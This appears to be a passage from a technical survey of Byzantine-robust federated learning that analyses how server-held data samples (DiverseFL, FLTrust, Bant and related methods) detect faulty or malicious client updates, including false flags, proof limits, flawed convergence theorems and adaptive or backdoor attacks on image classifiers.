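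The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of equally large clients. The variance of single-example gradients in the pooled data has two sources, the noise within each client and the differences between the clients' average gradients. Let h be the share that comes from differences between clients, and R the value of r for the pooled data. The r of a typical client is then about

(1 − h) / (h + 1/R)

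R averages 900 on MNIST, which gives an r of 900 if clients are identical (h = 0). If differences between clients account for 1% of the variance, r drops to 89, and at 5% it drops to 19. Even at the exact optimum, where R is infinite, r stays below 150 as long as h exceeds 0.7%. This explains how a few dozen images can be enough for a client that holds one or two digits, while predicting a gradient on pooled data with the same accuracy would take thousands.

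Toso and colleagues also separate the two sources of error in an analysis of linear regression. They find that the error from finite batches shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, while the error from real differences between clients does not shrink. If a server compares every client with one reference gradient, those differences remain however much data it collects. Guiding gradients remove them from the comparison, so more data helps.

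Individual clients can differ from the typical client the formula describes. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) compared the gradients of 250 simulated clients with the gradient on their combined data throughout training, and found a smaller gap for clients with more balanced labels. Near the shared optimum, the combined gradient is close to zero, so the gap is roughly the client's own gradient. Clients with balanced labels therefore have smaller gradients than clients with an unusual mix, and small gradients are harder to predict.

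The median and Krum risk excluding honest clients with unusual data. DiverseFL should instead risk excluding those with ordinary data, at least late in training. Losing them does less harm, because their updates are mostly noise by then and other clients probably hold similar data. But if all clients have much the same data, the server might flag nearly everyone, and training would stall.

This may not hold for very large networks. If a network can fit every client's examples perfectly, each client's gradient shrinks towards zero even with heterogeneous data. The noise shrinks as well, so r could go up or down.

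### False flags in the DiverseFL experiments

Prakash and colleagues tested the premise directly in their 23-client MNIST set-up. They followed ten honest clients and three label-flipping ones for 1,000 rounds. They trained the model with the oracle baseline so that the check's mistakes could not affect later rounds. The honest clients passed the direction test every time, and their length ratios stayed close to 1. The label-flipping clients almost always failed the direction test.

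Ten thousand honest updates without a false flag is a good record, but consecutive rounds are too similar to count as independent trials. The length ratios are more informative because they limit r. Each client's batch was 10% of its data, or about 260 images. If "close to 1" means at least 0.8, r was at most about 17 with a 1% sample, or 83 with a 3% sample. McCandlish and colleagues measured an average r of 900 on pooled MNIST with a different network. At that value, the typical ratio with a 1% sample would have been 0.35, and the server would have flagged honest clients constantly. The difference is large enough to suggest that heterogeneity helped.

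At r = 17, noise in only 10 directions would cause one or two false flags in 10,000 updates, so the direction test would have looked almost perfect on this task whether the noise had few directions or many. The perfect record therefore does not establish the number of noise directions, and the experiment cannot show how the test would do with harder data and a larger r.

CIFAR-100 is the hardest of the three datasets, and the only one on which 3% samples were clearly better than 1% samples. Under the model, the length test may explain this. On both CIFAR datasets, each client has about 2,170 images and averages over 217 of them. With a 1% sample, the server has 22 images, and the test starts to fail honest clients when r exceeds about 109. With a 3% sample, it has 65 images, and the typical ratio cannot fall below 0.55 at any r, so the threshold of 0.5 is safe unless the lengths vary a lot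 around their typical values. The larger sample would therefore have made a difference only on CIFAR-100 if r passed 109 there and stayed lower on the other datasets. This is a guess, because Prakash and colleagues report accuracy for these runs but not the number of false flags. With about five classes per client, a 1% sample also has only four or five images per class, which could distort the class proportions.

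### Several local steps

Clients in federated learning often take more than one step before they report. A client that takes E steps uses a new batch of m examples each time, so its noise averages out over about Em examples. The server takes every step on the same s images and gets no such reduction, so extra steps make an honest client's update look shorter relative to the server's.

Prakash and colleagues tested DiverseFL on CIFAR-10 with one to four local steps and 25 clients, six of them Byzantine. They cut the sorted data into 50 pieces and gave each client two at random. Each client had 2,000 images and used batches of 200, and the server held 60 images from each client. With four steps, DiverseFL matched an oracle baseline that also took four. If the steps are small enough that the gradient hardly changes between them, the typical ratio stays above 0.5 with one step for any r, but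 with four steps it falls below 0.5 once r exceeds about 257. The match with the oracle suggests that r stayed below that.

Four steps cover less than half of the client's data. Over several complete passes, the server's copy of the model would start to overfit the 60 images, and the gradient on them would shrink faster than the client's. The guiding update could then be too short instead of too long.

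### Adjusting the thresholds

Prakash and colleagues used the same thresholds throughout. These worked for small image classifiers with batches of a few hundred, but the best thresholds depend on r, m and s, which differ between tasks and even between clients.

The server could estimate r from the sample, using a method that McCandlish and colleagues devised for training on several processors. The average squared length of a gradient on a batch of B examples is ‖g‖² + v/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for ‖g‖² and v. If the squared length averages 151 for single images and is 6 for a full sample of 30, then v = 150 and ‖g‖² = 1. The gradient of a client that averages 300 images should then have a length of 1.22, compared with 2.45 for the guiding gradient, a ratio of 0.5. Limits of 0.25 and 1 would suit this client much better than 0.5 and 2, which would flag it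 about half the time.

This correction needs the client's true batch size and a reasonably stable estimate of ‖g‖². When r is much bigger than s, that estimate is the small difference between two large numbers, and it can be negative if the noise is concentrated in few directions. The server would then have no basis for setting limits and would need more examples.

### Unlucky samples

The model assumes that each round's errors are new, but DiverseFL's server uses the same images throughout training. A client with an unrepresentative sample may therefore be flagged repeatedly, and if no other client has a certain class, the global model may never learn it. Average false-flag rates would not reveal this. Prakash and colleagues name the bias from fixed samples as a key open problem, particularly for heterogeneous data. The regression analysis by Toso and colleagues avoids it by assuming that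 clients draw fresh examples every round.

Unlucky samples matter most when a few examples have very large gradients. *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning* (2022) deals with noise whose variance may be infinite, in which case r has no meaning. A client's dataset is finite, so its gradients have finite variance, but a few examples can still account for most of that variance.

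Suppose that one example in 300 has a gradient of length 600, at right angles to the gradients of the other examples, which are identical and have length 1. A sample of 30 misses these rare examples nine times in ten. The guiding gradient then has length 1, but a batch of 300 that contains one rare example gives an update of length 2.24. The server flags the honest client whenever the batch contains a rare example, which happens in about 63% of rounds. If the sample does contain one, the guiding gradient has length 20 and the server flags the client in nearly every round. Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length, at both the client and the server, would prevent this but would give the rare examples less influence.

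### Data that change after the server takes the sample

An honest client can also acquire new data. A hospital might start to see a new disease, or a phone's owner might begin writing in another language, while the server still holds the sample it received before training. In the DiverseFL experiments, the clients' data never changed.

The effect depends on how familiar the new data are to the model. For example, a softmax model might give the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on a client's old pictures of 3s and split the rest evenly among the other digits. The client then starts to collect 8s, for which the model still gives every digit a probability of 0.1. If all pictures of a digit are identical, and the pictures of the two digits have the same length as vectors, the gradient on the 8s is nine times as long as the gradient on the 3s. Once about a fifth of the client's pictures are 8s,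 its update is more than twice as long as the guiding update, and the length test rejects it. The direction test rejects the update later, because gradients for different digits are often nearly at right angles and the remaining 3s keep the inner product positive for longer.

The length test therefore rejects the client just when it has data the model has not yet learned from. If other clients hold 8s, the model will learn them anyway, the gradient on the 8s will shrink, and the client may start to pass again. If no other client has any, the model doesn't learn the 8s, so this client's updates stay long and the server keeps rejecting them.

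A fresh sample would solve the problem, and the server could request one at regular intervals or when a client that used to pass starts to fail. But each new sample moves more private data to the server and gives a dishonest client another chance to choose which data to send.

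## What has been proved about these checks

Experiments can show that a check stops certain attacks, but they cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A proof could rule it out by showing a limit on how far the trained model ends up from the best one, whatever the Byzantine clients send. The most solid result of this kind is for servers that have no data.

### The limit without server data

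In the five-client example, the server gets the same five vectors whether E or D is the Byzantine client. The honest average is (0.75, 0.25) if E is Byzantine and (0.75, −0.25) if D is, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is (0.75, 0), which is off by 0.25 either way.

Karimireddy and colleagues extend this argument to a whole training run. Let δ be the share of Byzantine clients, and let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. They prove that every training algorithm has a worst case in which the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at the best model, is still of order δζ² when training ends.

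The proof needs only one parameter θ. A share δ of the clients appear to have the loss μθ²/2 − hθ, where h = ζ/√δ, and the rest have the loss μθ²/2. There are two possible worlds:

- Everyone is honest. The average loss is μθ²/2 − δhθ, which is lowest at θ = δh/μ.
- The unusual clients are Byzantine and only behave as if they had that loss. The honest average is μθ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.

The server receives identical gradients in both worlds, so it ends at the same θ. That θ is at least δh/(2μ) away from the optimum of one of the worlds. In that world, the squared gradient at θ is at least (δh/2)² = δζ²/4, regardless of the number of rounds or the batch size. With δ = 0.2 and ζ = μ = 1, the optima are 0.447 and 0, and a server that stops halfway between them has a squared gradient of 0.05 in either world.

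*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit for a single round. An aggregation rule has coefficient κ if its squared error never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest updates, whichever n − f of the n clients are honest. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose that n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, the variance is 0 and the rule must return exactly 0. If the honest clients are instead the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0, the rule still returns 0, because its inputs are the same. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and the squared error is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

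With one attacker among 100 clients, this limit is about 0.01. Krum's coefficient is 1 + f/(n − 2f) and the median's is the square of that, ignoring constant factors, so both are about 1, far above the limit. Allouah and colleagues reduce the error to within a constant factor of the δζ² limit with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, before the server applies the median or Krum. In the five-client example, mixing turns D's update into (0.75, 0.25) and E's into (0.75, −0.25). These are the two possible honest averages, and the server still cannot choose between them.

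One way to avoid the limit is to use a model large enough to fit every client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the optimum, so an attacker's update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training reaches the optimum in this case if the honest gradients' variance is at most B² times the squared length of their average, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where c depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and a fifth of the clients Byzantine, B² must be below 0.083. It is 0.6 for the honest clients in the five-client example, so the theorem covers only mild differences between clients.

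### How a clean sample gets around the limit

The two worlds look identical only because all of the server's information comes from the clients. If the server has a root dataset that represents the honest clients, the reference gradient is about μθ − δh in the first world and μθ in the second, so the server can distinguish the two.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference of δh. If σ is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient, averaging s examples reduces the noise to σ/√s, which equals δh when s = σ²/(δh)². For h = σ, that takes 25 examples if the unusual clients make up a fifth of the federation and 400 if they make up a twentieth. Detecting the difference reliably takes several times more. A sample from one unusual client shows the full difference h instead of δh, so for h = σ the noise equals the difference with a single example. This is a mathematical reason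 to prefer guiding gradients when some kinds of data are rare.

Guiding gradients work here only if clients submit true samples of their data. If a Byzantine client holds ordinary data and submits a true sample of it, its guiding gradient will not match the updates it sends. If it submits a false sample that fits its updates, the two worlds again look identical to the server.

### The FLTrust and DiverseFL theorems

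Cao et al. and Prakash et al. each state a theorem that bounds the distance between the trained model and the best model θ*, for any number of Byzantine clients. Prakash et al. adapted Cao et al.'s proof, so the theorems share most of their assumptions. Both assume that the loss is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, which implies μ ≤ L. They also assume that clients take one local step per round, the server's samples are clean, and very large gradients are rare. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so neither theorem covers the experiments on photographs.

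The theorems differ on heterogeneity. Cao and colleagues assume that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, which rules it out. Prakash and colleagues let the distributions differ as long as no client's gradient is ever more than β away from the average gradient. Their bound after t rounds is

‖θᵗ − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ·‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + α(2 + ε)(4Γ₁ + β)/ρ

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 8α(2 + ε)Γ₂ + α(1 + ε)L

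Here α is the learning rate and ε is the upper limit in the length test, which was 2 in the experiments. The first term of the bound is what remains of the initial distance after t rounds. The second is the error that never goes away:

- Γ₁ is the sampling error of a guiding gradient at the best model. It is about 1.9σ₁√(d/s) for d parameters and s examples, where σ₁ measures one example's noise along the noisiest direction.
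- β is the error from differences between clients.
- The factor 2 + ε reflects how far an update can be from the truth and still pass the tests.
- Dividing by ρ adds up the errors from all rounds, with older errors counting for less.

The three parts of 1 − ρ describe how one round changes the distance from θ*. The square root is the progress from an exact gradient step, Γ₂ is sampling error that grows with this distance, and the last part is the harm that accepted updates can do.

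FLTrust's bound has the same form. Its second term is 12αΓ₁/ρ, with no β, and

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΓ₂ + 2αL

The sampling error falls slowly with the size of the sample and grows with the size of the model. For a model with 199,000 parameters, like DiverseFL's MNIST network, and 78 images per client, Γ₁ is about 96σ₁. Reducing Γ₁ to σ₁ would take about 710,000 images from each client, while the whole MNIST training set has 60,000. Neither bound includes the number of Byzantine clients, so β keeps its full value even when every client is honest and plain averaging would converge to θ*.

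### A condition that no loss can meet

Both theorems bound the final error only if |1 − ρ| < 1, so that the distance shrinks from round to round. DiverseFL's theorem fixes the learning rate at α = μ/(2L²), which is 0.25 when L = 1, μ = 0.5 and ε = 2. The square root in 1 − ρ is then 0.97 and the last part is 0.75. These add up to 1.72 before sampling error is added, so the first term of the bound grows by 72% every round.

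Other values of μ and L give the same result. Writing x for μ/L, the two parts add up to

√(1 − x²/4) + (1 + ε)x/2

The square root is at least 1 − x²/4, and x²/4 is less than x/2 for every x between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore always above 1, even with perfect samples and for any limit ε in the length test. With ρ negative, the stated inequality is false even at t = 0, where it would require the initial distance to be smaller than itself.

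FLTrust's theorem does not specify α, but the square root in its bound comes from an appendix lemma that requires the same value, μ/(2L²). The last term, 2αL, then equals μ/L. In the example, the sum is 0.97 + 0.50 = 1.47, and again exceeds 1 for every μ ≤ L.

No choice of learning rate fixes the proofs. An exact gradient step can at best reduce the distance to 1 − αL times its previous value, because the gradient is at most L times the distance. FLTrust's proof adds 2αL for the harm from accepted updates, for a total factor of at least 1 + αL. DiverseFL's adds (1 + ε)αL, for a total of at least 1 + εαL. If αL is above 1, the added term alone exceeds 1. Neither bound shrinks during training, so as stated, neither theorem guarantees anything about the final model. The accuracy that both groups measured does not depend on the theorems.

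More careful algebra would not be enough to repair these proofs, because "any number" of Byzantine clients includes all of them. If the loss is ‖θ‖²/2, the gradient is θ itself. Assume that the server's sample is perfect and that every client sends the same vector, just under 90 degrees from θ. FLTrust gives every client the same tiny trust score, then divides by the sum of the scores, which restores their full influence. The model then moves almost at right angles to the direction of the optimum. With α = 0.5, its distance from the optimum grows by 12% per round and triples in ten rounds. DiverseFL also accepts vectors almost twice as long as the guiding gradient, which increases the distance by 41% per round.

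If half the clients in this example are honest, the distance still shrinks by about 10% per round under the worst attack that passes DiverseFL's tests. If only one in ten is honest, the distance shrinks under that attack only when α is below about 0.06. A correct theorem for DiverseFL would therefore have to account for the share of honest clients.

A stricter test, Cao and Lai's distance test applied around each guiding gradient, could probably also support a valid proof if ξ is below μ/L and the samples are large enough. With such a ξ, identical data and a perfect sample, every update the distance test accepts brings the model closer to the optimum, even if all clients are Byzantine. A ξ this small would reject honest client D if the test used one shared reference gradient, but not if it used D's own guiding gradient.

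### Using the server's data in only a few directions

A server can also combine its own gradient with the clients' gradients instead of using it only to judge them. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues treat each round as semi-verified mean estimation, the problem of estimating an average from many untrusted vectors and a small clean sample.

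Their method relies on the fact that attackers who shift the clients' average a long way in some direction also increase the variance in that direction. Each round works like this:

1. The server discards extremely long updates and finds the p directions in which the others vary most.
2. If the variance in the p-th of these directions is above a threshold λ, it removes some updates at random. Those that lie far out in the p directions are the most likely to go. It then repeats the calculation.
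3. Once the variance is below λ, it takes the p components from its own gradient and all other components from the clients' average.

The server's data therefore have to be accurate in only p directions instead of all d. Let φ be the share of honest clients, m the number of examples per client, and σ² the largest variance of a single example's gradient in any direction. If an attacker corrupts clients at random, p is above 8/φ and λ is above (32σ²/m)(1 + 2d/(φn)), the expected squared error is at most

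3σ²p/s + 15λ/(2φ)

plus a negligible term. With at least about d/φ clients, suitable choices of p and λ give an error of order

(σ/√φ)·(1/√s + 1/√m)

The error does not depend on the number of parameters, d. Liu and colleagues put the error of earlier methods such as Zeno at √d times as much. If the attacker can see the gradients before choosing which clients to corrupt, the 1/√m in the error becomes 1/√(φm).

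They also prove a lower bound of the same order when d is large enough relative to s/m, so no method can do much better in general. Even unlimited data at the clients cannot replace the server's sample. If a fifth of the clients are honest, the attackers can form four more groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest one, and the server can identify the honest group only by using its own data.

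The guarantee is independent of the number of parameters, d, only if the number of clients grows with d. Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a network of about 25,000 parameters, 50 images at the server and 500 clients, up to 400 of them Byzantine, with about 120 images each. For this setup, the theorem bounds the squared error by about 5,100σ². The server would have a squared error of at most about 510σ² if it used only its own 50 images, which is better than the theorem guarantees with the clients. The theorem would give the smaller bound only with more than 5,000 clients of the same size.

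In experiments, the method performed better than the theorem guarantees. It generally beat Zeno, distance filtering and training on the server's images alone, most clearly with 400 Byzantine clients. In a linear regression, also with 400 Byzantine clients, all the filtering methods did about equally well with 20 parameters, and the new method did best with 50 and 100. The new method used p = 5 in this regression, although the theorem requires p above 40. However, the only attacks tested were random noise and reversed gradients, and all clients drew their data from one distribution, as the theorem assumes.

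The five-client example suggests how the method would treat heterogeneous data. The five updates vary most along the second axis, because of D and E. With p = 1 and a threshold high enough that no client is removed, the server takes the second component from its own gradient and averages the first over all five clients. E therefore has no influence on the rare class, but neither does D. The result is (0.6, 0.25) if the root dataset is representative. If it lacks the rare class, the result is (0.6, 0), the same as with plain averaging.

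### Proofs that need only one honest client

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) allows clients' data to differ and requires only one honest client in each round. Like Zeno, its methods measure how much each client's gradient would lower the loss on the server's sample.

Molodtsov and colleagues also report a mistake in Zeno's convergence proof. The proof treats the average loss on the server's sample as an unbiased estimate of the new model's true loss. That would be correct if the model existed before the server drew the sample, but the server uses the sample to decide which gradients to keep, so the new model will tend to have a lower loss on those few images than on others. Molodtsov and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping one sample and including the difference between its loss and the true loss in their bound.

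Their first method, Bant, weights each client in proportion to how much its gradient would reduce the loss. It averages these weights with those from earlier rounds, so that an honest client keeps some influence after an unlucky batch. Byzantine clients also keep some of their earlier weight, so the server ignores any gradient that would raise the loss in the current round. The second method, AutoBant, searches for the weights that give the lowest loss on the sample after the combined step.

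The theorem for AutoBant does not require a convex loss. It assumes that the squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the average is at most H, plus less than a twelfth of the average gradient's squared length. With k honest clients and a small enough learning rate α, the squared gradient averaged over T rounds is at most

4A/(αT) + 6Lασ²/k + 3H + 2e(s)

where σ² now stands for the total variance of a client's gradient. A is how far the initial loss on the server's sample is above its minimum, so the first term fades with more rounds. The second is ordinary gradient noise and falls as the number of honest clients rises. The last, e(s), is the error from the server's limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s. The theorem for Bant requires a convex loss, and its first term is larger by a factor of at least n/k.

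Neither longer training nor a larger server sample removes the 3H term. The server's sample comes from its own distribution, as if it were one more client, so even an unlimited sample would not represent the whole federation. The term also does not depend on how many clients are Byzantine. With one attacker among 100 clients, nearest-neighbour mixing leaves an error of order ζ²/100 without any server data, so its guarantee is much stronger than AutoBant's when attackers are few. AutoBant's theorem is useful when most clients are Byzantine, because no rule without server data can give a guarantee in that case.

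Molodtsov and colleagues tested their methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's sample was 100 recordings from a public dataset, so no hospital had to share any. The task was to detect several heart abnormalities. For atrial fibrillation, the F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and are at best 1, were:

| Attack and share of Byzantine hospitals | No defence | FLTrust | Bant | AutoBant |
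|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Label flipping, 60% | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Random gradients, 60% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Honest average reversed and halved, 80% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Small shift that imitates the majority, 40% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

They say FLTrust fails because it relies on an honest majority, but its trust scores do not need one, and Cao and colleagues found low errors on MNIST with up to 90% of clients Byzantine. The failure against random gradients is especially surprising, since a random vector in a large network is nearly at right angles to any reference gradient and should get almost no weight. A difference in the set-up may be responsible.

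AutoBant has the stronger theorem but scored lower than Bant in four of the five rows. The theorem assumes that the server finds the best weights exactly. In the experiments, the search left small weights on Byzantine clients, and Molodtsov and colleagues attribute AutoBant's less stable training to this.

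## Dishonest samples and attackers who know the check

The theorems on these checks and nearly all of the experiments assume that the server's sample is clean. This is a strong assumption for DiverseFL, because each sample comes from the same client it is used to check. The checks also rely on harmful updates looking different from honest ones, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to make a harmful update look honest.

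### A client whose labels were wrong from the start

Suppose a software error at a hospital swapped two diagnoses years before the hospital joined a federation, and nobody noticed. The hospital sends the server a random sample of its records, as DiverseFL requires, and the sample contains the swapped labels too. The server's guiding update and the hospital's own training both use the wrong labels, so the two results agree and the hospital passes both tests in every round. It would also pass if someone had swapped the labels on purpose.

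In the softmax model from earlier, if a client labels a picture of a 3 as a 7 and the server has the same picture with the right label, their gradients are 96 degrees apart before training. Once the model gives the label 3 a probability of 0.9, the gradients are 135 degrees apart and the client's is 12.7 times as long as the server's. If the server's copy is also labeled 7, the two gradients are identical throughout training.

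In the five-client example, E can pass the check by giving the server a sample that fits its update (0, −1). With a guiding gradient of (0.1, −0.9), E's cosine is 0.99, slightly above the 0.98 of the honest client D. The server then averages all five updates and gets (0.6, 0), as it would with no defence.

Passing the check therefore shows only that a client trains on the kind of data it gave the server, not that the client is honest. DiverseFL can still catch later faults, such as a failing memory chip or labels that someone changes after the server has the sample. An audit that reruns training on the client's own data would not expose the swapped diagnoses either, because it would use the same labels.

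How much harm the wrong labels do depends on who else has the same kind of data. Let a share m of the copies of a picture have the label 7 and the rest the label 3. The average gradient is then the picture multiplied by

p − (1 − m)e₃ − m·e₇

which is zero when the model gives the 3 a probability of 1 − m and the 7 a probability of m. The model goes on recognising the 3 as long as most copies have the right label. When 23 clients split MNIST by class, however, two clients can hold most of the images of one digit, and a hospital may be the only one that treats a certain disease.

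Clients cannot corrupt a root dataset. FLTrust's server would compare the hospital's update with correctly labelled records from elsewhere. In the five-client example, E would get no weight whatever sample it offered, but D would also have less influence. Rassou and Gonzalez note that the root dataset has to be both clean and representative of the clients' data, and cleanness is usually easier for a server to ensure.

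Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may still fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or the server collects poisoned examples from the internet. A poisoned root dataset would distort the server's judgement of every client, whereas a false sample in DiverseFL distorts only its judgement of the client that sent it. As future work, Cao and colleagues suggest a root dataset whose parts have different levels of trust. Samples from clients could enter such a dataset at a low level of trust, but they did not test the idea.

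### How DiverseFL's threat model changed

In October 2020, Prakash and Avestimehr presented DiverseFL as a defence against attackers and relied on people to inspect the samples. In May 2021, the team proposed inspection by experts and an automatic label check. In a later version, Prakash and colleagues built and tested the label check.

The server first trains a small model on clean data that its own staff have collected and labelled. It places this model in the enclave and runs each client's sample through it. If the model's predictions match too few of the client's labels, the server excludes the client from all of training.

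Prakash and colleagues flipped the labels at 8 of the 23 clients. They set the pass mark at 70% on MNIST and 30% on the harder CIFAR-10. The server's clean data was 10%, 5% or 2% of the training set, and even 2% was enough to catch every poisoned client on both datasets. DiverseFL then matched the oracle baseline. Without the label check it lost a good deal of accuracy, as did the median, so the weakness in the thought experiment also appears in experiments.

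Two percent of the training set is 1,200 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, at least ten times as many as FLTrust's server uses by default. DiverseFL with a label check therefore needs a root dataset as well as a sample from every client.

The final version, from 2022, assumes that clients are honest but may malfunction, and its title replaces the previous version's "Byzantine-Resilient" with "Secure and Fault Tolerant". This narrower claim suits the example of accredited hospitals, which have good reason to send clean data, and a computer that breaks during training has usually supplied a good sample beforehand. The claim doesn't cover the hospital with the swapped diagnoses, which is honest and has working computers but still supplies a wrong sample.

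### What inspection can catch

Flipping every label, as in the test, is the easiest attack to detect. If a model classifies 90% of a client's images correctly, its predictions will match almost none of the flipped labels. If a share w of the labels are wrong, the client's score is about 0.9(1 − w), which stays above 70% until w reaches 22%. A client with ten equally common digits could mislabel every example of one digit and still score 81%.

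That gap matters because an attacker may care about only one class. In a test on hand-drawn sketches with plain averaging, *Federated Art Chase* found that label flipping worked only when the attackers relabelled most of the targeted class. A pass mark for the whole sample does not prevent such relabelling if the class is a small part of the client's data.

The label check can also reject honest clients. A 1% sample on MNIST has 26 images, and the model must get 19 right to reach 70%. If a client holds a digit that the model recognises only 75% of the time, the client would fail by chance in 31% of cases. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the check may misclassify samples. Judging by their results, this did little damage in their test, where the clean data came from the same training set as the clients' data and so probably covered every class.

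If the server's clean data lacked a class, the model could never classify examples of it correctly. A client that held only that class would score zero and be excluded before the first round. This is worse than what happens to D under FLTrust when the root dataset lacks the rare class, because D might regain some weight in a later round.

A human expert would recognise a rare disease better than a small model would. But two hospitals may apply different diagnostic criteria and give the same scan different labels, each correct by local standards. An inspector can see that the labels disagree but has no neutral way to decide which hospital is wrong. Prakash and colleagues suggest having people verify suspicious samples offline, but this would show them records that the enclave is supposed to keep private.

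### The region of accepted updates

Even with a clean sample, an attacker can pass DiverseFL's two tests with a wide range of updates. The direction test accepts half of all directions. An update at 89 degrees to the guiding update and nearly twice its length passes both tests but contributes only about 3.5% of the progress the server expects from that client. Its component perpendicular to the guiding update is almost twice as long as the guiding update.

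When data are heterogeneous, an update nearly perpendicular to the guiding gradient can make the model worse at some classes. Suppose E in the five-client example holds common data, has an accurate guiding gradient of (0.9, 0.1), and sends (0.2, −1.7). The inner product is 0.01 and the length ratio is 1.89, so the server accepts the update. The average of all five updates becomes (0.64, −0.14), and the model gets worse at D's class.

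The direction test, as Prakash and colleagues define it, cannot be made stricter. It compares the sign of the inner product with a threshold, and the sign of a nonzero number is either 1 or −1, so every threshold from 0 up to 1 gives the same result. The server could limit the angle instead, but sampling noise also produces wide angles. Under the earlier noise model, with 300 images at the client and 30 at the server, a typical honest client is more than 60 degrees from its guiding gradient once r, the ratio of noise to squared gradient length, exceeds 68.

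FLTrust, by contrast, gives an update at 89 degrees to the reference gradient a weight of only 0.017 and rescales it to the reference gradient's length. An attacker gains more from a smaller angle because the update gets more weight, but the update then also pushes partly in the right direction.

A simple case shows the size of the difference. Let every honest update equal the reference gradient, and let a share b of the clients push sideways together. The largest angle by which they can turn the server's result has the tangent 2b/(1 − b) under DiverseFL's tests and b/(2√(1 − b)) under FLTrust:

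| Share of attackers | DiverseFL | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27° | 6° |
| 60% | 72° | 25° |
| 90% | 87° | 55° |

The advantage shrinks when honest clients differ. If honest updates have a cosine of 0.3 with their average, and the parts perpendicular to that average cancel, attackers who make up 20% of clients can turn FLTrust's result by 36 degrees. FLTrust gives each honest client a weight of 0.3, while attackers can choose the angle of their updates, and the best choice gives each of them about one and a half times that weight. Under DiverseFL, attackers can turn the result by at least 59 degrees.

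These figures assume that attackers know the gradient the server will compare their updates with. In DiverseFL they do, because a client has its own sample, the current model and the learning rate, and can repeat the server's calculation. FLTrust's server keeps its root dataset private, so real attackers would have to estimate the reference gradient.

Some harmful updates look ordinary. In Karimireddy and colleagues' copying attack, malicious clients send copies of another client's update. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, describe these copies as indistinguishable from legitimate updates. FLTrust gives each copy the same weight as the original. DiverseFL compares each copy with the copier's own sample, so it might reject the copy if the two clients' data differ enough.

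### FLTrust against an attack on its own rule

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against attackers who know the rule, the reference gradient and every honest update, and who search for the most damaging vectors. With 20% of the clients malicious, the error rates were:

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attack on its rule | Median, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
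| MNIST, q = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Smartphone sensors | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The gap in error between FLTrust under attack and plain averaging without an attack is widest on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at 0.04. In a separate run on MNIST with 60% of the clients malicious, FLTrust's error was 0.04, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. All clients in that run had the same distribution (q = 0.1), so it does not cover heterogeneous data. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust also withstood up to 60% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where q was 0.5, and up to 40% on the smartphone users' data.

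On all six datasets, the attack designed for FLTrust did the same damage, to two decimal places, as the older attack aimed at the trimmed mean. The newer attack's search starts from the older attack, so it may have failed to improve on it. The search tried 100 random directions for each malicious vector, which is very few for a network with more than 100,000 parameters.

But the same attack was far stronger than the older one against a weakened version of FLTrust, in which the server included its own update in the average. On MNIST, the older attack, aimed at the trimmed mean, gave an error of 0.10, while the new attack gave 0.94. This shows that the search can find damaging vectors when a rule allows them, which makes the results for the standard version more convincing. Still, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

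An attacker who knows the check can do more damage when the root dataset is biased. On the tissue images, with 60% of the root dataset from one class, the error was 0.13 without an attack and at most 0.20 under the four older attacks. Under the attack designed against FLTrust's rule, it was 0.89, about the error of random guessing among eight classes.

Prakash and colleagues did not run a comparable test of DiverseFL. None of the five kinds of bad update they tested was designed to pass the check, so their results support the final version's claim about malfunctions better than the original claim about attackers.

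### Backdoors and later tests

DiverseFL stopped the backdoor in its own test, but Prakash and colleagues assumed that the malicious clients had given the server correctly labelled samples. The server therefore compared updates trained on partly mislabelled images with guiding updates computed from correctly labelled ones.

If the samples had contained the same mislabelled images, the directions would have agreed, and only the fivefold scaling of the updates would have revealed the attackers. The label check might have helped, since about half of each attacker's images were mislabelled. An attacker's score on MNIST would have been around 50% at best, well below the pass mark. But on CIFAR-10, where the pass mark was 30%, an attacker would have passed if the server's model recognised more than 60% of its images.

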